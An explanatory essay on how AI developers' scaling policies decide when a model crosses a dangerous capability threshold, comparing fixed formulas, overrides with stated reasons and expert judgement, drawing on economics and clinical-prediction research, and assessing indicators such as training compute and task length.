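# Trigger rules for AI capability thresholds: fixed formulas, judgement and reasoned override

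## What a trigger does in a scaling policy

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer commits to having certain safeguards in place, or to halting its work, depending on what its models can do. Some companies call theirs a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable current models. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Each developer needs a trigger rule, which is a procedure for deciding that a model has become dangerous enough for the policy's commitments to apply.

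Developers usually have to decide whether a model has reached a threshold shortly before they want to release it. Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to release it in two weeks, but one test result is close to the level at which it promised stronger safeguards. The people who decide whether the model has reached that level normally work for the company that wants the release. If they decide that it has, the release waits until the stronger safeguards exist. Otherwise, the company releases the model under safeguards it built for a weaker one.

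### The if-then structure

A scaling policy is a conditional promise. The developer describes a dangerous level of capability (the capability threshold), commits to testing for it, and names the safeguards that a model at that level needs. If a model reaches the threshold and those safeguards are not in place, the developer halts its development or release.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, is a simple example of this structure. Under it, Anthropic could deploy or store a model in only two cases. In the first, the model's capabilities were far enough from every threshold that the existing safeguards, called ASL-2, were appropriate. In the second, the model's capabilities had passed a threshold, but Anthropic had put the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place and had confirmed through a follow-up assessment that the model needed nothing stricter.

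To make the ASL-2 case, Anthropic had to show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A model just below it did not qualify.

A trigger does not have to lead to a halt. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have raised its safeguards automatically once a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version now in force, requires the company to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, and get an outside review of any risk report it has heavily redacted for the public once a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay its work only in certain situations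 that depend on its competitors.

The question also arises before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into sandboxed research, use by employees, and availability to outsiders, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company that trained it, so a trigger that applies only at release comes late.

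Anyone designing a trigger rule therefore has to know what the finding will set off. A false alarm, which reports a crossing that did not happen, does little harm if it leads only to an extra round of tests. It does much more if it stops training. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that late in 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He added that no incident had prompted it. Companies can and do stop without a trigger, but a trigger is meant to make them stop when they would prefer to continue.

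### Threshold, indicator and trigger rule

When people talk about "the threshold", they often conflate the threshold itself with an indicator and a trigger rule. For example, a developer might write that a model has crossed the threshold when it scores 60 per cent on a certain test. That sentence contains all three, and it helps to distinguish them.

A capability threshold is a level of danger in the world, such as a model being able to do the work of a trained engineer. Nobody can observe it directly. An indicator is a measurable quantity that bears on the threshold, such as a test score or the length of task a model can finish. The trigger rule is the stated procedure for using the indicator values to reach a finding of "reached" or "not reached". A determination is that finding when named people make it formally.

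The threshold, the indicator and the rule can each fail even if the other two are sound. The threshold may describe the wrong danger. The indicator may understate what the model can do because the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. The rule may set the line at a score that a model reaches only long after it has become dangerous.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much the distinction matters in practice, because it is one of the few with numbers in it. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic spells out as follows:

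- The company observes or expects twice the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them, "extended" meaning over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

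Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, a baseline year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". Because progress compounds, a year at double the rate would bring a scaleup of about 81 times (9 × 9), rather than 18.

Anthropic's policy defines a threshold but does not fix the indicator for it. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed the threshold. Under the trigger rule, the threshold is met "if we determine" that one of the two situations it describes holds. So a policy can put a precise number into its threshold and still have no formula for deciding when the threshold is met. Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026, and concedes in its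 changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something measurable.

### Four designs on one scale

Trigger rules differ in how much the developer settles before the results come in, ranging from everything to only who will decide. Four designs span this range, and they are easiest to compare when applied to the same case.

In an invented example, a developer sets its capability threshold at the ability to do a junior research engineer's work without help. Its indicator is the share of 200 tasks from its own engineers' backlog that a model completes. If the policy has a cutoff, it is 60 per cent. The new model completes 116 tasks, or 58 per cent. People inside the company also know that the testers had one week for elicitation instead of the usual four, and that several engineers have begun handing the model whole projects.

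| Design | What the policy fixes in advance | What happens at 58 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Indicator, line and consequence | The finding is "not reached" and the release goes ahead |
| Rule with override and stated reasons | Indicator, line and consequence, plus who may override and to whom they must explain themselves | The finding is "not reached"; a named official may hold the release anyway, with written reasons |
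| Judgement guided by listed indicators | The indicators that officials must consider, and who decides | Nothing follows from the score alone; officials weigh it with the other indicators |
| Free judgement | The threshold and who decides | Officials decide on whatever evidence they choose, with or without the score |

Under the automatic rule, the short week of testing and the engineers' new habits make no difference. That looks foolish here, especially since the gap is within the noise of the test. If the tasks are independent of one another, a model with a true success rate of exactly 60 per cent would still score 58 or lower about three times in ten. But the rigidity is also useful. If the score had been 61, nobody could have set it aside by finding reasons to dismiss it in the last week before release. The rule would have stopped the release even if those reasons were good, for example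 if some of the tasks had leaked into the training data.

An override lets the official take the two awkward facts into account. The finding stays "not reached", and the line stays at 60 for the next model, but she can act as though this model had crossed it. She writes to the board, or whichever reader the policy names, that one week of elicitation was too short and that she is holding the release for a retest. At 61 per cent, the same clause would let her release a model that the rule would otherwise block, again with an explanation. The weakness is that if she does nothing at 58, the release goes ahead and no one has to explain why, unless the developer also requires reasons for results near the line.

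Guided judgement can look very similar to a rule with an override, since people have the last word in both, but it has no default answer. With an override, the rule has already produced an answer, and anyone who departs from it has to do so visibly. Under guided judgement, two committees with the same file could reach opposite findings at 58 per cent without either breaking the policy. An outsider can check that they considered every indicator on the list, and perhaps whether their reasoning is any good, but not whether they reached the result the policy called for.

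Free judgement leaves even less to check. The officials might never have ordered the 200-task test, or might have ordered it and disregarded the result. They may still be right, since experts who know the model well could give more weight to the engineers' habits than to any score, and hold the release when an automatic rule would have allowed it. But a reader of the policy could not have predicted the decision and would struggle afterwards to identify anything it violated.

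Results this close to a threshold also occur in practice. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR reviewed the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and calculated from its figures an acceleration of 1.97 times, where the threshold requires a doubling. An automatic rule with its line at 2 would have returned "not reached". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) instead called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

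### Where the published policies fall

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fall in the judgement half of the scale and mostly define their thresholds in words. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons describes AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It gives no numerical definition of significant help or a basic background.

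The current version of Anthropic's scaling policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets out the decision procedure. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that covers, among other things, whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They pass the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, but in most cases neither has to approve it. The officer's duties also include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the officer decides what a word like "significantly" means.

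This is loosely guided judgement, because the company chooses its evidence as it goes. The guidance was tighter until October 2024, when Anthropic changed the policy to rely on a reasoned case instead of evaluations specified beforehand. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out its AI research threshold of the time for the model Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The risk reports record the company's reasons, as an override clause would, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

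Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas of capability. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August, but version 2 remains the latest one published. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

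OpenAI's model Astra is the clearest example of how the company applies the framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra has capabilities at the framework's Critical level. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, the company found that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes that threshold in words, as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The decision clearly drew on experts as well as indicators. The phrase "cannot rule out" is also a sign of judgement, since a rule with two possible findings cannot classify that answer unless its designers decide beforehand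 which finding it counts as.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, is the newest listed on Google DeepMind's site. The company identifies capability levels that call for extra precautions, commits to detecting when a model reaches them and plans how to respond. It involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This puts the framework closer to free judgement than Anthropic's policy, at least in what a reader can learn about who decides and how.

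Most working examples of automatic rules, and of rules that officials may override if they give reasons, come from fields outside AI, such as central banking and bank regulation.

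## Choosing between a formula and judgement

Economists have argued for decades over whether central banks should set interest rates by a published rule or by their officials' judgement at each meeting. The best-known argument for a rule comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that even officials who understand the economy and want exactly what the public wants can do worse by choosing the best action each time than by sticking to a rule. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics called this a time consistency problem and said it arises in many policy decisions. A developer that sincerely promises to halt has the same problem, because it may later have good reasons to break the promise.

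### Why a sincere promise can fail

The simplest example in Kydland and Prescott is a flood plain where everyone would be better off if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, the sensible thing is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government announces that it will never build any. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else, and the government would never have to prove that it meant it. But people can predict that a sensible government will protect houses that already exist, so they build, and then the government builds the levees. The country ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though nobody lied or miscalculated.

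The general version has two periods. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for people's decisions, and $S$ for the welfare of society. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on both policies: $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Their second decision, $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$, also depends on what they did before. When the second period arrives, $x_1$ is in the past. An official who then picks the best policy for the situation at hand chooses $\pi_2$ so that

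$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

An official who could fix $\pi_2$ before the first period would add one more term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The factor outside the bracket measures how much people's earlier decision changes with the policy they expect, and the bracket measures how much that change matters to society. If either is zero, deciding on the day is as good as deciding in advance. Neither is zero on the flood plain, because people build houses there when they expect levees, and the houses are costly to protect.

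Central bankers took notice because the same logic applies to inflation. In the model, unemployment drops below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, so the central bank is tempted to create a little surprise inflation. People anticipate this, and the economy ends up with high inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed how surprising it is that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, without a greedy despot or conflicting goals to explain it.

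In an invented example, a developer's leaders promise to hold back any model that crosses a threshold before the stronger safeguards are ready, and they count harm to the public as their own loss. In made-up units, the safeguards cost 10 if the product division starts a year ahead, and nobody can build them quickly. Releasing a dangerous model without them causes an expected harm of 30, while halting costs 20 in lost business. The leaders are sincere when they make the promise, because they would lose less by halting than by releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards.

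Then a rival launches a comparable model. A halt would now mean a loss of 50, partly because customers would leave and partly because the leaders think, perhaps rightly, that the rival is less careful than they are. By their own honest estimate, they should release the model. The head of product expected this. Her division pays for safeguards and suffers from a halt but does not bear the harm to the public, so she spent nothing on safeguards, and the total loss is 30. If she had been certain that the leaders would halt a model without safeguards, she would have spent the 10, and the model would have been released with safeguards and without a halt.

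The missing safeguards correspond to the houses on the flood plain. A government may also delay legislation because of the promise, and a rival that expects the developer to break it has no reason to slow down.

The argument applies only to the extent that people behave differently because they expect a halt. If nobody does, the extra term is zero and the leaders lose nothing by deciding on the day. People who want fixed triggers often worry instead that executives who want a release will read ambiguous evidence in its favour. A company could also address that bias by giving the decision to someone with no stake in the release. An independent decision-maker would not help the invented developer, because its leaders have already weighed the public's interests correctly and still choose to release.

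Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which promises a delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, looks a lot like the invented case. The resemblance is weak evidence, since companies also change promises because they drafted them badly. Anthropic is more likely to want to keep the narrower promise when the time comes, but a product division that foresees the exceptions has less reason to prepare for a halt.

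### What makes a rule binding

A formula does not bind a company that can rewrite it. If the invented leaders could move the cutoff in the week of the rival's launch, the head of product would expect them to, and she would still build nothing. Bordo and Cochrane (2025), summarising a talk by Christopher Waller of the Federal Reserve's board, write that rules need a mast and a rope, a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up before they sailed past the Sirens. A scaling policy lacks at least the rope if the company can amend it on its own authority.

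Kydland and Prescott suggested that rules should be simple, so that everyone notices when an official departs from them, and slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. They imagined Congress passing rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. An AI developer could similarly delay any looser trigger long enough that it would not apply to the model that created the pressure to loosen it.

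They also gave a reason not to keep adjusting the rule. In one of their simulations, a government repeatedly estimated how firms responded to an investment tax credit, then set the best credit given that estimate. The economy did better for two rounds, got worse after the third, and ended up clearly worse off than if the government had left the credit alone. With other numbers, the process swung more widely each round instead of settling. A developer that retunes its trigger after every model, while its teams adapt to each new version, could get into a similar loop, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

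Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to compare candidate rules using a tested theory of how the economy responds, but they admitted that no such theory existed yet. Until one did, they preferred policies such as steady growth in the money supply. AI developers also lack a tested theory of how a test score relates to harm in the world. The paper's argument can therefore show that binding oneself to a rule has value, but not that any particular cutoff is a good one.

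### What a rule written early leaves out

In the invented case, a binding rule can be costly when safeguards fail through nobody's fault. Suppose the head of product does her part, but the safeguards still fail with probability $p$. If they fail, the binding rule makes the company halt at a cost of 50, so the rule costs $10 + 50p$ on average. Deciding on the day costs 30, because nobody builds safeguards. The binding rule is therefore better only if $p$ is below 40 per cent. An override could bring the average cost down to $10 + 30p$, but only if the official using it can tell an honest failure from neglect and allows release only after an honest failure.

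Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, worked out when it is worth deciding in advance what a law requires. In his terms, legislators settle the content of a rule before people act, while courts settle the content of a standard afterwards, when they apply it. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because legislators have to find out beforehand what speed is safe, but standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would say and each court has to work out an answer. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often, but the work may be wasted if the situation is rare or different each time.

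Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard here, because findings about dangerous capabilities are rare and each new model differs from the last. To set a formula, a developer would have to do expensive research to learn which test score corresponds to real danger. No model might approach the threshold for years, and by then the test may be obsolete. But many people need to predict the finding, which favours a formula. The product division, for example, has to know whether to start building safeguards, and it can plan around a number more easily than around a word like "significantly". A standard also delays the research until a model is close to the threshold, which may be two weeks before the release date.

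Kaplow distinguished this choice from the choice between simple and complex law, a difference that critics of numerical triggers sometimes miss. A cutoff of 60 per cent on a test is a simple rule. The developer could add that the cutoff drops to 50 per cent when testers had less than four weeks for elicitation, which would make the rule more complex but still fix its content in advance. Such conditions cover only the circumstances that the drafters foresaw, and with a new technology there may be many that they did not foresee.

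*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to laws for frontier AI. Here a rule might require developers to test models by a particular protocol, while a principle might require only that systems be safe and secure. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know what behaviour would serve its aim, but they are more expensive to enforce. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles and probably becoming more rule-based over time, though it accepts that some requirements could be rules from the beginning.

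The paper lists the assumptions behind this advice: the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can live with the uncertainty. Finally, it assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so it recommends combining principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and urges governments to build up their capacity to regulate.

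A company that cites this argument for its own policy must accept the oversight as well as the flexibility. Existing scaling policies provide much more flexibility than oversight. The expected shift towards rules has also not been steady, since Anthropic moved in the opposite direction when it switched to a reasoned case in October 2024.

Guided judgement can also sound more constraining than it is. Charles Plosser, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, complained about central bankers who call their decisions "data dependent". According to Bordo and Cochrane, he argued that the phrase constrains nobody unless the bank also specifies which data it means and how they affect the decision. A policy under which officials "consider" a list of indicators specifies only the data.

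### Formulas against experts

Binding decision-makers to a formula leads to worse decisions only if their judgement on the day would have been better than the formula. Psychologists have studied how often this is the case for most of a century. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on studies that had compared experts with formulas on the same predictions, counting between 16 and 20 depending on how strictly they were selected. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one. Almost all the studies tested predictions of success in education or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

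In a study of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota, a clerk predicted each student's grades by putting their high-school rank and aptitude-test score into an equation that researchers had fitted to earlier students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, also predicted the grades. They had the same two numbers, along with personality and interest tests, further aptitude scores, an eight-page form completed by the student, and an interview. The clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 for the men and 0.70 for the women, where 1 would be perfect. The counsellors' predictions correlated at 0.35 and 0.69. The difference was not statistically significant, so the counsellors' training and extra information did not make their predictions measurably more accurate than the clerk's.

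A study of 1,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois is closer to the problem of a dangerous model, because the two kinds of error have different consequences. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his crime, sentence and age, and counted how many pointed to success. The count's predictions of success were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 per cent for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists also set aside an unknown number of cases as "doubtful", which the formula could not do. Their figures would probably have been worse if they had been forced to classify these cases.

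Another of Meehl's examples suggests that experts can recognise the relevant features of a case but cannot combine them into a sound prediction. Skilled readers of case files rated various features of each case, and a crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the clients' progress with a correlation of 0.52 on 47 new cases. When the same readers made their own overall predictions from the same interviews, those predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

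A later review, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), covered 136 studies and found formulas "almost invariably equal to or superior" to experts. It counted case-conference discussion as part of the expert method, so a safety committee that reaches a finding through discussion is using the same method as those experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled many studies, estimated that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

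The formula's average lead of a tenth is real but not huge, and Meehl acknowledged weaknesses in the early studies. Little was known about how good the experts were. Some researchers had tested a formula on the same cases they used to fit it, which makes it look better than it is, while others had chosen its weights by judgement or other inefficient methods, which makes it look worse. These weaknesses don't justify believing that an experienced person with more information will normally beat a simple formula, but they leave open whether the best experts would. Meehl wanted long-running studies to find out whether good predictors stay good or are just lucky for a while.

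### When people may overrule the formula

Nobody proposes to ban developers from looking at test scores, so the practical question is usually what happens when people see the formula's answer and can depart from it. Meehl described a case in which they obviously should. An equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the equation, but anyone can see that this one makes the trip very unlikely.

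The exception covers only facts that, like the broken leg, are easy to verify and have a strong, undisputed effect on the outcome. For the invented model that scored 58 per cent against a cutoff of 60, a log showing that the testing software crashed on a third of the tasks would qualify. The short week of elicitation is a less clear case, because it suggests that the score is too low but not by how much. An official's feeling that this model "seems different" would not qualify.

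People who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find more exceptions than there are. In a study by Melton, described in Meehl's book, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins small enough to be luck. Pollock records that counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to be less accurate than the equation, although this result was of borderline significance. Having the table of predictions did help the poor predictors, who did as well as the good ones when they could use it. The counsellors were graduate students and grades are fairly easy to predict, so the study does not settle much by itself.

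*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied fifteen firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red by predicted performance, but managers could still hire whom they liked. After the test was introduced, new employees stayed about 15 per cent longer. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who more often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available ended up with employees who left sooner. If managers had mostly based these exceptions on information the test didn't capture, the exceptions should have improved their results. Managers may also want things other than long stays, but the firms had high staff turnover and were trying to reduce it.

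Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant goes free before trial, and many of them first see an algorithm's estimate of the risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when overriding it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to recent dramatic events.

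That minority is the best evidence that overrides can be worth having, but it is hard to make use of. The researchers could identify the good judges because each had decided many cases. If a policy gives everyone the same right to override, most overrides will come from the other nine-tenths.

### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

All of these studies had many similar cases, and in nearly all of them the researchers eventually learned the outcomes, such as students' grades or whether employees stayed. Capability findings have neither many similar cases nor outcomes that researchers eventually learn. Distinguishing a method that is right 80 per cent of the time from one that is right 70 per cent of the time takes roughly 290 cases by the usual statistical standards. If the twelve developers with published policies each made four findings a year and applied both methods to every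 one, they would need about six years to collect that many, and by then the models would have little in common with those at the start.

Even then, somebody would have to establish which findings were right. If a developer holds a model back, nobody sees what an attacker would have done with it. If the developer releases the model and no disaster follows, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. It is hard to name an event that would have shown whether METR was right about Anthropic's research threshold.

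Bail decisions have a milder version of this difficulty, since no one can see whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Angelova and her co-authors could estimate this because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. A developer has one chief executive deciding about one model, and no identical model has been randomly assigned to a stricter company for comparison.

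The psychologist Gordon Allport's objection to formulas now looks stronger for AI than it did for people. He argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. In practice the studies went against him, because treating people as members of a large group predicted their behaviour quite well. For a new frontier model, there is hardly any comparable group. Earlier models are the obvious candidates, but they were weaker, and the question is whether the new model can do something they could not.

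The accuracy advantage of formulas, the best-established finding in the literature, does not transfer to trigger rules. Researchers fitted most of the successful formulas to past outcomes. Without outcomes, experts have to set the coefficients by judgement, so the formula is only an earlier opinion from the same sort of people who would otherwise decide at the end. Deciding earlier helps because nobody is waiting for a release yet, but the experts have not yet seen the model.

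The consistency of formulas does carry over to AI thresholds, because it does not depend on knowing the outcomes. A formula gives the same finding for the same indicator values, whichever company or committee applies it, whereas the case readers in Meehl's book judged the same files inconsistently. A formula can be consistently wrong, but outsiders can then see the error in every case and argue for a correction. They have no single error to correct when a committee errs differently each time. The finding that people rate separate features better than they combine them is also useful, at least as a working assumption. A developer could have experts score each indicator separately before anyone discusses the overall answer. Burgess's simple count suggests that even crude weights may be good enough, provided the drafters pick relevant facts and know whether each one counts for or against the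 threshold having been crossed.

A formula also still resists pressure, within limits. Executives cannot argue with a fixed rule that is slow to change, but they may still be able to shorten the elicitation, so that a model scores 58 when it would have scored 61. A formula moves the pressure from the finding to the measurements, where outsiders may find it harder to see. It protects the finding only if the policy also fixes how the testers work and someone outside the release decision checks that they followed those procedures.

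Even an inaccurate formula can help by making people examine their reasons for departing from it. Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Federal Reserve, told the conference described by Bordo and Cochrane how she used interest-rate formulas such as the Taylor rule. She did not think the bank should follow one mechanically, but when her intuition differed from the rule, she had to consider whether any factors could justify the difference. An official who has to explain why a model at 61 per cent is safe must do the same, and will sometimes find no good explanation.

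### Which design suits which threshold

An automatic rule makes most sense where a false alarm does little harm. If crossing the threshold only leads to another month of tests or tighter security around the model's files, a false alarm wastes some money, so the developer can set the threshold low and apply it without debate. An automatic rule also works well where the developer is under severe pressure and the indicator is close to the danger itself, as when testers watch a model carry out an entire attack without help. It works poorly where a single noisy test would stop a major release, because a company that thinks the result absurd will probably amend the policy, and people will then expect it to do so again.

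For a halt or a long delay, a rule that allows overrides with stated reasons is usually the better choice, provided that the developer has an indicator it mostly trusts. Teams can prepare for the default finding, and an official can still act on a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out. The hiring and bail studies suggest that most overrides will be mistakes, so someone must be able to reject a bad explanation, or at least penalise the official for it. If the only person who reads the reasons is a colleague who wants the same release, the rule constrains the official no more than free judgement would, and it adds paperwork. Overrides also need to be rare, and a company that departs from its formula for every second model should replace the formula.

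Judgement guided by listed indicators suits a threshold that people do not understand well enough to quantify. Much of biological risk is like this today. Several kinds of evidence bear on it, and nobody knows how to weigh a good score on a written test against the fact that the model has never guided a novice through real laboratory work. Combining these in a formula would suggest that the drafters know more than they do. Schuett and colleagues' assumption about oversight then matters most, because without a default answer the only protection against a finding that suits the developer is an informed outsider who can see the evidence and object in time. The developer also gives up most of the commitment that Kydland and Prescott wanted, and its product division will plan knowing this.

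Free judgement is useful when a danger appears that no one had listed. If testers find an unexpected ability, the developer should not wait for an approved indicator before acting. As a permanent arrangement, free judgement would suit decision-makers with no stake in the release and a long record of being right, but no developer deciding about its own models has either. It works better as an emergency power to halt development or release, lapsing once the developer has written down what to measure.

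## Choosing what to measure and where to draw the line

A trigger rule needs an indicator and a line, the value at which the finding changes to "reached". In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed whether developers could share one indicator, pretraining loss. It measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular tasks. Developers already track this single number closely, but nobody knows which value is dangerous. Indicators tied more closely to a particular danger tend to be slower and harder to measure.

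### What makes a good indicator

An indicator should rise and fall with the harm the threshold addresses, and the developer should be able to measure it before having to decide. The indicator should mean the same thing for different models, including other companies' models if several companies share the rule. A company should find it hard to change the number without changing what the model can do. The indicator should also keep distinguishing between models as they improve. A test stops doing so when it saturates, meaning that every new model scores close to 100 per cent.

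Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set similar tests for deciding which research a cap on computing power should cover. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They would also rather count harmless work as dangerous than dangerous work as harmless. They point out that counting everything a company does would pass all their tests. An indicator can also pass by being crude. For example, a rule that fires for every new model is impossible to game, but it produces so many false alarms that no company would keep it for long.

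### Five candidates

None of the five indicators below passes every test. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Tracks the harm | Known before the decision | Comparable across models | Hard to game | Keeps distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weakly | Yes, even before training | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | Indirectly | Yes, before later training stages | Within one company | Partly | So far |
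| Task length | For some harms | Yes | Yes, on the same tasks | Partly | No, without new tasks |
| Human-uplift trials | Closely | Rarely | Poorly | Partly | Until most participants succeed |
| Speed-up of AI research | Closely, for one threshold | Often too late | Poorly | Surveys are easy to sway | Yes |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as posing systemic risk. Developers can forecast compute early and measure it easily, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

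Compute has become a worse proxy since then. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI were mostly written on the assumption that models improve through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A pretraining compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the newer model. Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less reliable. If their efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a baseline year, then after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the compute to train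 an equally capable model, and can stay under a threshold that the model would once have exceeded.

METR's task length measure is the time a human programmer would need for the longest software tasks a model can complete about half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces its rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The measure is easy to understand, and METR applies it to every company's models. But Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could only place the true figure between 5 and 66 hours. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, whereas real jobs involve other people and goals that change along the way. These faults are tolerable in a threshold for software engineering, but task length is of little use in one for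 biological weapons.

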